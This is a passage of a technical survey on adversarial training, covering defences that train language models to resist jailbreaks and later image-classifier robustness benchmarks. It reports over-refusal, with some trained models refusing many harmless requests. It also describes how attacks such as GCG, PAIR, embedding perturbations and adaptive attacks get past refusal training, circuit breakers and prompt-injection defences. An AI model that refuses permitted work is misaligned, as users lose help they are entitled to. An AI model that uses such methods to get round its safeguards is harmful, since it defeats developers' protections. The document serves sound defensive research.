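Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply anyway, and most adversarial training of language models is meant to prevent them.

### What changes with text

Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't adjust it in tiny steps, as they can by changing a pixel's colour value by 1/255. They have to search for a damaging combination of tokens instead. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which ones to try.

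Text also has no natural equivalent of a small ε, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and a complete rewrite can preserve it. A jailbreak needn't stay close to any original prompt either. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) explains that an image classifier should keep the same label under small changes, whereas a chat model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt.

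Researchers therefore report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the percentage of test prompts that elicit a given harmful behaviour. The benchmark covers 510 behaviours, and for most of them a language model judges whether each response counts. A response counts if the tested model clearly tries to comply, even if its answer is wrong. As with images, the result depends on which attacks the evaluators run. It also depends on the judge, which can count a harmless response or miss a harmful one, whereas checking an image classifier's predicted label is trivial.

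A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. So researchers also measure usefulness with tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and MT-Bench (conversations scored out of 10), and count how often the model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

### Training on searched text

Early attempts to train on a fixed set of harmful prompts did little for robustness. R2D2, a method from Mazeika and colleagues, instead updates the prompts during training. It uses GCG, the text-search attack mentioned earlier, which takes about 20 minutes to produce one prompt against a 7-billion-weight model. To save time, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 prompts and improves eight of them by five search steps before each weight update. It resets a fifth of the pool every 50 updates. Free adversarial training similarly saves computation by reusing perturbations.

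If x′ is an attacked prompt, the loss is

−log(1 − p(harmful answer | x′)) − log p(refusal | x′) + ordinary loss on harmless conversations.

The first term makes the harmful answer less likely, the second makes a fixed refusal more likely, and the third discourages the model from refusing everything. The method is PGD training with a discrete search instead of gradient steps. Like a targeted attack on an image, the search aims for one particular harmful answer, so it may miss other ways the model can fail.

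Training took 16 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. GCG then succeeded against the trained model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. The gains were smaller against attacks that work differently from GCG, just as a network trained for one norm gains less robustness when tested under another.

### Perturbing the embeddings

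Each token enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers that can vary continuously. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) run ten gradient steps on these numbers, keeping the change to each token's embedding within a fixed ℓ2 limit. This is close to ordinary PGD training. Most perturbed embeddings match no real token, so no user could type them. The method therefore works only if resistance to them carries over to real text.

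Xhonneux and colleagues' first version, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses nearly the same three-part loss as R2D2 but replaces the first term with log p(harmful answer | x + δ). The change matters when the harmful answer is already unlikely. Cutting its probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers R2D2's term by only 0.009 but lowers CAT's by 2.3. CAT therefore keeps training the model to make the answer even less likely, and the researchers had to add cut-offs to stop this from going too far.

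Their second version, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations. It compares the trained model's probabilities p with those of the frozen original, p₀:

h = log [p(safe | x + δ) / p₀(safe | x)] − log [p(harmful | x + δ) / p₀(harmful | x)],

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25 the target is h = 2, so training aims to make the safe answer e², or about 7.4, times more likely relative to the harmful one than it was originally. Beyond that point the loss pulls the model back. CAPO resembles TRADES in comparing a perturbed output with a clean one, except that the clean one comes from a different, fixed model.

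The results varied by model and attack. On Mistral-7B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%. But it cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to write prompts, only from 90% to 77.5%. On Phi-3-Mini, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time both before and after CAT, but never after CAPO. Fine-tuning with the CAPO loss but no perturbations left GCG's success rate almost unchanged, so the search for perturbations is essential here too.

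Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks can substitute for GCG, which needs more compute. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points, and the PAIR results show that the relationship doesn't extend to every text attack.

CAPO and CAT require far less computation than R2D2, but the estimated difference depends on R2D2's training settings. Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million forward and backward passes for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT, so R2D2 needs about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and 700 times as many as CAT. For R2D2, they assume 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, based on its public code. Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 updates with eight prompts each, which would need about 10 million passes, or 44 times as many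 as CAT.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found that R2D2's refusals depended partly on how a request was phrased. It would refuse "Tell me a story" but accept a politer version, and it answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands. They think this explains why R2D2 could still look useful on MT-Bench, the usefulness test in its original evaluation. The problem can also go unnoticed on MMLU, because evaluators usually run it without the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a chat. With that formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. A CAT-trained version of a similar model refused 217, and the model without adversarial training refused none.

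### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for perturbations to the model's hidden layers instead of its input, as Kumari and colleagues did for images. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) splits the model into early layers f and later layers g. The method searches for the perturbation δ that makes g(f(x) + δ) most likely to produce a harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse under that perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four layers at once, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and only at the prompt's token positions.

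Hidden layers represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so researchers hope that one perturbation there may stand in for many differently worded prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues had to set the limits on these perturbations by trial and error, as with images.

On Llama 3 8B, the GCG attack succeeded 19.7% of the time against the original model, 3.9% after refusal training without attacks and 0.9% after training with perturbations. The PAIR attack succeeded 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3% of the time, respectively. The MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The perturbations were applied to the embeddings as well as the hidden layers, so this comparison doesn't show how much perturbing the hidden layers added. In a separate test on Llama 2, the method took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, which again suggests that pass counts exaggerate the reduction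 in compute.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) further reduces the compute LAT needs. Its method trains small corrections to the activations instead of training all the weights, and searches for perturbations on a reduced copy of the model that keeps only the most important neurons. Its experiments cover classifiers built on language models, not models that write open-ended answers.

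### Rerouting harmful representations

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, drop the search for attacks altogether. They reason that many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, so it may be easier to disrupt the activations that produce the answer than to anticipate the prompts. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train on two sets of text. For harmful text, the loss is

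max(0, cos(r₀, r)),

where r₀ and r are the activations of the original and trained models. It reaches zero once the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones, at which point the model usually produces nonsense. For harmless text the loss is ‖r₀ − r‖, which keeps the activations where they were. FARE, the method for image encoders, has a similar retention term, but FARE also searches for the worst perturbation. Circuit breakers have no inner maximisation, so they are a representation-level defence and not adversarial training in the strict sense.

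The average attack success rate across ten tests, one of them with no attack, fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. R2D2 averaged 31.7% on the same tests, but it began from a different model, a Mistral model without chat training. MT-Bench scores dropped by less than 0.1 points for both Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Wrongful refusals on a set of real user requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. Models trained on text about one category of harm were best protected against that category and closely related ones.

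### Mixing discrete and continuous attacks

CAT's weakness against reworded prompts suggests starting the continuous search somewhere other than the original prompt. Dékány and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, first reword a harmful request and then perturb the embeddings of the rewording. The allowed set is

{x′ + δ : x′ is a rewording of x, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε}.

MixAT uses rewordings of the request in half the batches and the plain request in the other half. It has the same kind of three-part loss as before. In the terms used for images, it combines a data-centric change with a projected gradient search.

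They also ran the most useful comparison of these methods, with seven tests on the same 40 harmful requests. A request counts against the model if any of the seven succeeds, the same worst-case rule that AutoAttack applies to images. GCG never succeeded against R2D2, but at least one other test succeeded on 77.5% of requests. Each cell in the table gives this worst-case success rate as a percentage (lower is better), then the percentage of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered (higher is better).

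| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 / 98.8 | 90.0 / 98.0 | 100.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 77.5 / 33.6 | – | – | – |
| CAT | 67.5 / 50.0 | 82.5 / 48.4 | 92.5 / 52.4 | 82.5 / 42.0 |
| LAT | 97.5 / 93.2 | 67.5 / 84.4 | 75.0 / 78.8 | – |
| MixAT | 15.0 / 74.0 | 25.0 / 40.0 | 15.0 / 40.4 | 7.5 / 47.2 |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 7.5 / 56.4 | 15.0 / 47.6 | 5.0 / 46.8 | – |

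MixAT has by far the lowest attack success rates, but on three of the four models it refuses more than half of the harmless requests. Dékány and colleagues claim that it offers the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness. The claim is convincing for Zephyr-7B but less so for Llama 3, where the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released (the table shows a retrained one) had an attack success rate of 40.0% and answered 63.6% of the harmless requests. Which model is better depends on how serious a wrongful refusal is.

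The sample is also small. Six successes in 40 requests give a rate of 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%.

Two more experiments support the min-max approach. When Dékány and colleagues generated all training attacks in advance against the original model, the worst-case attack success rate on Llama 3 rose from 25% to 52.5%. When they trained on rewordings without any continuous perturbation, it was 70%. They estimate that training Zephyr-7B costs about $192 with R2D2, $20 with CAT, $11 with MixAT and $8 with LAT. Adding GCG prompts to MixAT raises its cost to about $80.

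Figures from different papers are much harder to compare. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 is 7.5% in this comparison, 59.9% according to Zou and colleagues, and 60% in Xhonneux and colleagues' table (but 40% in their text). The prompt format, the judge and the attack's settings could each explain part of the gap.

### Generated prompts

Adversarially trained models often still fail on fluent, ordinary rewordings made without an optimiser. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of data, citing Schmidt and colleagues' result that robustness requires more examples. CAT finds the worst perturbation around each training prompt, but those prompts cover little of what users might write.

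Their remedy, distributional adversarial training, resembles the use of generated images. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they use a diffusion language model to generate 1,000 prompts likely to lead to the harmful answer, and keep the 16 most effective. They then run CAT on these 1,600 prompts. They prove that if the generator's prompts differ from real ones by at most η in total variation (a distance between probability distributions) and the loss never exceeds M, the average worst-case loss on the two differs by at most 2Mη. The practical method departs from the theorem by keeping only the most effective prompts, which changes their distribution.

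Hu and colleagues report that their method is substantially more robust than earlier ones. They compared it with CAT, LAT, MixAT and circuit breakers on 100 harmful requests, and matched the number of weight updates across the models they trained. Like Dékány and colleagues, they tested all the methods under one protocol, but they used different attacks and requests, so the two sets of figures can't be merged.

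### Results under stronger attacks

Circuit breakers failed first. Zou and colleagues had reported that an attack with unlimited changes to the embeddings succeeded only 9.6% and 15.7% of the time. Rates that low for an unlimited attack are one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reached 100% with a few simple changes to the attack. This result mainly discredited the original test, because real users can't edit embeddings and Xhonneux and colleagues found that unlimited embedding attacks break their own models too.

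The later break, which used real text, is reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to twelve published defences, three of which rely on training. They reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench requests. The other two, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. The adapted attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested, and the success rate against Meta SecAlign was 96%, compared with 2% for a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, and warn that their figures are not comparable across defences because each was tested on its own benchmark.

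They conclude, as researchers did for images, that training on attacks prepared in advance fails and that only optimising the attack during training has given meaningful robustness. They count circuit breakers as training on prepared attacks, although that method trains on harmful answers instead. They did not test R2D2, CAT, LAT or MixAT, which do optimise attacks during training. The published attack success rates for those four come mostly from standard attacks. The history of image defences suggests that a tailored attack would raise them, though only testing would show by how much.

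Unreliable judges can instead inflate attack success rates. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers agreed with an automated judge on only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 responses it had marked as harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample exaggerates the problem because it contains only responses that one judge had already flagged, many of them from attacks that try thousands of prompts and keep whatever the judge flags. But it shows that a high success rate may partly reflect the judge's mistakes. If the measured rate is 60% and half of the positives are false, the corrected rate is 30%. Sheshadri and colleagues had suspected the same problem with their own judge, and estimated that in some cases most of the attacks counted as successful were false positives.

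### Model size

Larger models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within six model families, from 7 to 70 billion weights, and work from 2026 mostly agrees:

- *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) finds that size does not predict robustness across seven models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and that their ranking changes with the measure of success.
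- *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) finds that larger models cost more to attack without becoming equally more robust.
- In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), the middle of three reward models (models that score answers) was generally the most robust.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, using GCG to generate the attacks. Nearly all the tasks were classification, such as spotting spam, where it is clear whether an attack has succeeded. Five rounds of training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each example took more to process. They were also more robust when the attacker's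 text appeared in a somewhat different position from the one used in training, but models of every size failed when it moved to the start of the prompt.

The attacker had the advantage at every fixed model size, needing less than double the computation to restore a 2% success rate after the developer doubled the computation for adversarial training. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defence, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually favour the developer, though the trend would have to continue well past the sizes they tested. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* supports this possibility, since the defence compute it measured grew more slowly than model size, but its models were spam classifiers too. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studied models that search for relevant documents, and also found that robustness followed a smooth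 scaling law after adversarial training but not before.

Evidence on chat models is limited. In Dékány and colleagues' table, moving from the 14-billion-parameter to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lowers the worst-case attack success rate from 15.0% to 7.5% with MixAT and from 92.5% to 82.5% with CAT. These are differences of three and four requests out of 40.

### Use by developers

Howe and colleagues call adversarial training an industry-standard way to improve robustness, and expect that leading developers combine it with other defences, such as filters on inputs and outputs. Mazeika and colleagues say that developers usually use red teaming (deliberate attempts to break a model before release), filters and refusal training. Neither group says which training method any particular company uses for its current models.

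Tests of released models measure all these defences together. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judges agreed. The models resisted most attacks, including almost all that used a fixed disguise, but sustained attacks that adapted to the models' responses still broke them reliably. Robustness did not improve steadily from one version to the next.

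## Head-to-head comparisons of the families

A fair comparison of the five families requires testing networks against the same attacks at the same budget. Leaderboards do this, but the networks on them usually differ in data, size and loss all at once. Controlled studies change one factor and keep the rest fixed, so they are more informative about each family, but there are few of them and none covers all five.

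### RobustBench standings

The next table shows leading RobustBench entries under ℓ∞ attacks, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The standings come from version 1.1.1 of Croce and colleagues' software, whose newest entries date from 2024, so they omit later results such as the 74.97% that Wu and colleagues' vision transformer reached on CIFAR-10. RobustBench doesn't list losses or the number of extra images, so those columns come from the original papers. A dash marks an unknown detail.

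| Dataset | Network | Clean | Robust | Weights | Generated images | Loss or other ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 366 million | 300 million | – |
| CIFAR-10 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% | 366 million | 300 million | Activation rule |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-82-8, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.11% | 71.59% | 79 million | – | – |
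| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% | 267 million | 50 million | TRADES |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | Two networks | – | Mixture with an ordinary network |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10, Cui and colleagues | 92.16% | 67.73% | 36 million | – | Decoupled divergence |
| ImageNet | Swin-L, *MIMIR* | 78.62% | 59.68% | About 200 million | – | Masked-image modelling |
| ImageNet | Swin-L, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* | 78.92% | 59.56% | About 200 million | – | – |
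| ImageNet | The same network with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% | About 200 million | – | Activation rule |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% | Two networks | – | Mixture with an ordinary network |

Swin-L is a large vision transformer. The generated images are a data-centric component, and TRADES and the decoupled divergence belong to the regularisation family. MeanSparse is a representation-level method and MixedNUTS is an ensemble. They all build on the search for perturbations from projected gradient training.

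RobustBench's results cast doubt on the gain of about two points that Amini and colleagues reported for MeanSparse. They measured 75.28% after adding it to the strongest CIFAR-10 network, but RobustBench lists 73.10%, which is below the 73.71% for the same network without it. The leaderboard has six such pairs across three datasets and two norms, and the MeanSparse version scores lower in every one, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached, so an attack stronger than the one in the original paper must have produced these figures. The tables don't name the attack, but the obvious candidate is one that computes gradients as if MeanSparse left every activation unchanged. Without the reported gain, Wu and colleagues' 74.97% has the better claim to the CIFAR-10 record.

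MixedNUTS works roughly as intended. Compared with the best plain network of the same architecture as its robust member, it loses about one point of robust accuracy on each of three datasets but gains 1.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.6 on ImageNet and 7.9 on CIFAR-100. These differences are approximate because the robust member may not be exactly that network. The only RobustBench ensemble that combines several robust networks has three ResNet-50s and reaches 51.56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.25% for a single PGD-trained ResNet-50. The ensemble also used self-supervised pre-training, so the gain may not come from combining networks.

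### Changing one ingredient at a time

Several papers have more than one network on RobustBench, and some of those networks differ mainly in one respect. For example, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) has entries for the same architecture trained with and without extra real images. The last two rows of the table compare networks from different papers because no paper on the leaderboard varies only the loss.

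| What changed | Dataset and norm | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra real images, WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 57.14% | 65.87% | 8.7 |
| Extra real images, WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 74.50% | 80.53% | 6.0 |
| Extra real images, WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 30.03% | 36.88% | 6.9 |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, extra real images | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 62.76% | 65.87% | 3.1 |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, generated images | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 60.73% | 64.20% | 3.5 |
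| WRN-70-16 to WRN-106-16, generated images | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 64.20% | 64.58% | 0.4 |
| WRN-34-10 to WRN-70-16, no extra images | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 56.26% | 57.61% | 1.4 |
| TRADES to decoupled divergence, WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 67.31% | 67.73% | 0.4 |
| TRADES to decoupled divergence, WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38.77% | 39.18% | 0.4 |

More data helps most, adding six to nine points. Going from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16, which has about seven times as many weights, adds around three points. Changing the loss adds less than half a point. Cui and colleagues' network must also have trained on extra or generated images to score so highly, but the number of images and the length of training may differ from Wang and colleagues' version. Those differences could easily account for half a point.

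Early generated images were slightly less useful for training than extra real ones. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a WRN-70-16 reached 66.56% robust accuracy with extra real images and 64.20% with generated ones. Wang and colleagues later reached 70.69% with images from a newer generator.

### Three losses under one recipe

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of losses comes from a test by Gonçalves and colleagues of their add-on, A3. They trained two architectures on three datasets with PGD training, TRADES and MART, keeping the number of attack steps, the learning-rate schedule and the length of training the same. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, without any add-on.

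| Dataset | Network | PGD training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 44.28% | 46.98% | 45.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 48.18% | 49.33% | 48.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 21.26% | 23.05% | 22.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 23.70% | 25.51% | 23.96% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 16.42% | 14.80% | 16.92% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WRN-34-10 | 18.79% | 18.20% | 19.31% |

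On average, TRADES gains 0.9 points over PGD training and MART gains 0.7. TRADES does better than PGD training on both CIFAR datasets but worse on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. MART is ahead of PGD training in all six rows, though usually by about half a point. Replacing the ResNet-18 with a WRN-34-10, which has about four times as many weights, adds between 1.8 and 3.9 points, so model size again matters more than the choice of loss.

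The training recipe matters at least as much as the choice of loss. In the study that introduced adversarial weight perturbation, PGD training of the same Wide ResNet reached 52.60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at its best checkpoint, compared with 48.18% in this table. The two runs nominally use the same method, yet the 4.4-point gap between them is larger than any difference between losses here. When a new loss beats a published PGD figure by three or four points, the gain may therefore come only from a better learning-rate schedule.

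Gonçalves and colleagues then combined each of eight representation-level add-ons with every loss, architecture and dataset, making 18 comparisons per add-on. A3 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 to 4.3 points, 2.3 on average, and had the highest score in 16 of the 18. CAS and CIFS, which suppress suspect channels, lowered that accuracy in all 18.

These results make A3 the best-supported representation-level add-on, and its average gain is larger than that of either loss. But A3's designers ran the comparison, and nobody has reported an attack built for A3. The history of MeanSparse is a good reason to wait for such an attack before relying on these gains.

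### A simple method against a complex one

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, asked which parts of a complicated regularisation method are worth having. They compared two ways of enlarging the margin, the distance from an image to the nearest point at which the network changes its answer. The simple method, from 2018, estimates the ℓ∞ margin with one gradient calculation:

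margin ≈ (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁,

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z_k that of the strongest wrong one. It adds a penalty when the estimate is too small. The complex method, DyART, runs the FAB attack to find a point on the boundary and computes accurately how the margin changes with the weights. It also starts with a period of ordinary training (a burn-in) and penalises small margins exponentially.

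Brooks and colleagues trained a VGG-16, an older and smaller image network, on CIFAR-10 with the simple method, then added parts of DyART to it. The next table gives the most robust version of each, judged by Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

| Method | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
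| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and a heavily weighted exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB and a smoothed boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The simple method with two additions is the best of the five by a wide margin against the single attack, but it has no robustness under AutoAttack. Brooks and colleagues still conclude that the burn-in and the exponential penalty greatly help robustness, but their last column doesn't support this, since those two parts improved resistance to only one attack.

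A likely explanation is that the simple method enlarges the network's scores, though Brooks and colleagues did not check their size. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the true margin unchanged, because the top and bottom of the formula's fraction both grow 100-fold. But to save computation, the simple method treats the bottom as a constant when it updates the weights, so the update can make the margin appear to grow just by enlarging the scores. Large scores make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish, which is the scaling problem that AutoAttack's DLR loss avoids.

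They credit DyART's success to its accurate margin gradients. That is plausible, but they never tested the gradients separately, and DyART is also the only version with all the parts. They also didn't train a VGG-16 with PGD, so the study doesn't show whether either method beats standard PGD training. RobustBench allows a rough comparison for DyART, listing a WRN-28-10 at 63.89% robust accuracy. According to Brooks and colleagues, DyART's designers trained on ten million generated images. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a WRN-28-10 trained with the TRADES loss reached 63.35% with one million generated images and 63.69% with 20 million.

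### Architecture and training settings on ImageNet

ImageNet comparisons have mostly concerned architecture. *Competition on robust deep learning* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that scored each network by its average accuracy at perturbation budgets of zero, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. At each budget, an image counted only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. The rules barred gradient-masking components and networks with more than 350 million weights.

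The researchers used their own method, with three-step PGD and mostly the same settings, to train several types of network. Swin transformers were the most robust, although the researchers cut some of the other runs short for lack of time and compared those at equal training length. Larger Swin networks had higher clean and robust accuracy. Stronger augmentation, softened labels and weight averaging together improved robustness significantly, but the researchers didn't test each one separately.

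Starting from a network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset, gave about the same robustness as starting from random weights but took much less time, so pre-training mainly saved computation. Dong and colleagues report that adversarial training takes three to five times as long as normal training, which agrees with the four passes per update that three attack steps require.

Training with a budget of 8/255 instead of 4/255 improved accuracy at 8/255 but reduced it more on clean images and at 2/255. The 4/255 budget was chosen because the score averaged accuracy across all four budgets. Another network would have ranked first under a different scoring rule.

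### Thirty networks under four norms

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, using the same 1,000 or so images for each test. Their attacks, like FAB, look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The size of that perturbation for image x is d(x), and robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with d(x) above ε. A single run therefore gives robust accuracy at every budget, so they didn't have to choose one.

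The comparison combined several attacks because no single attack finds the smallest perturbation on every image. It started with seven search methods, including a new version of Auto-PGD, and varied them with random restarts and different target classes. It measured computation in queries, each a single forward or backward pass. At each step, a greedy procedure gave more queries to whichever attack would tighten the estimates most per extra query, averaged over 17 of the 30 networks, until it reached a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. The resulting combinations worked almost as well on the other 13 networks, which were used as a check.

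At the usual budgets, the largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 29 of the 30 networks under ℓ2, 20 under ℓ1 and 13 under ℓ∞. The biggest difference was on ImageNet under ℓ2, where one network's accuracy was 15.5% against the combination and 20.3% against AutoAttack. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points on the 13 held-out networks. The new attacks therefore give no reason to doubt the many published ℓ∞ results at 8/255, but ImageNet results under ℓ2 may be several points too high.

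To rank the networks, Scionis and colleagues imagine a perfect defence that combines the strengths of the whole pool. For each image, it is as hard to fool as the network that resisted longest. Their Defense Optimality Index is

area under the network's curve of robust accuracy / area under the imaginary defence's curve.

The area under such a curve equals the average of d(x), with d(x) set to zero for any image the network gets wrong without an attack. The index is therefore the average perturbation needed to fool the network, as a share of the average for the imaginary defence.

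The table shows ten of the CIFAR-10 networks, with their AutoAttack accuracies at the usual budgets and their ranks out of 20 from the index.

| Network | Trained for | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | Rank, ℓ∞ | Rank, ℓ2 | Rank, ℓ1 | Rank, ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (larger network) | ℓ∞ | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 1 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| Cui and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 67.8% | 70.9% | 10.3% | 2 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
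| Wang and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 67.8% | 71.1% | 11.3% | 3 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 61.9% | 67.3% | 14.7% | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Plain PGD training, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 51.0% | 59.3% | 4.7% | 11 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| ResNet-18, first of a pair | ℓ∞ | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% | 9 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| ResNet-18, second of the pair | ℓ2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% | 12 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Single-norm training | ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% | 16 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
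| Training on three norms | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% | 15 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Single-norm training with TRADES | ℓ0 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 1 |

Each accuracy is measured on 1,000 images, so its standard error is up to 1.6 points. The plain PGD network scores 51.0% on these images and 49.25% on the full test set. The gap of nearly 17 points between it and the two leading networks is still far too large to be chance. Cui's and Wang's networks are level at 8/255 and have index values of 83.8 and 83.7, which is further evidence that the change of loss made little difference.

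### Changing the budget or the norm

Gowal and colleagues' network is 1.3 points behind the leaders at 8/255 but ranks first on the index, with 87.7. To see how this can happen, suppose accuracy falls linearly as ε grows, from 92% on clean images to zero at 30/255 for network A, and from 88% to zero at 33/255 for network B. A leads by 67.5% to 66.7% at 8/255, but B is ahead at budgets above 10/255. The area under B's line is 5% larger, close to the actual difference between the index values.

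Gowal's network is less accurate on clean images and still behind at 8/255, so its lead must come from larger budgets. (Scionis and colleagues report seeing ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the usual budget for only one pair of ImageNet networks, but their index values imply other cases.) It is doubtful that this lead is worth having. Bartoldson and colleagues found that perturbations of 8/255 can already make a picture look like another class to people, so measuring robustness far beyond that budget partly rewards a network for keeping a label that no longer fits. The index removes the need to pick one budget, but it gives a lot of weight to budgets that few people would pick.

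Rankings by accuracy also change with the budget. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks change rank by at least five places over the range tested, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet networks change by at least two. Some of these changes probably mean little, because the networks' accuracies are so close at very small and very large budgets that a tiny difference can move a network several places.

The norm matters far more than the budget. The two ResNet-18s come from one paper and differ mainly in the norm used in training. Training for ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞ lowers accuracy by 13.5 points under ℓ∞ attacks but raises it by 11.4 points under ℓ2 attacks and 37.8 under ℓ1 attacks. The two leading ℓ∞ networks are only 10% or 11% accurate under ℓ1 attacks. Years of progress under ℓ∞ have carried over partly to ℓ2 and hardly at all to ℓ1.

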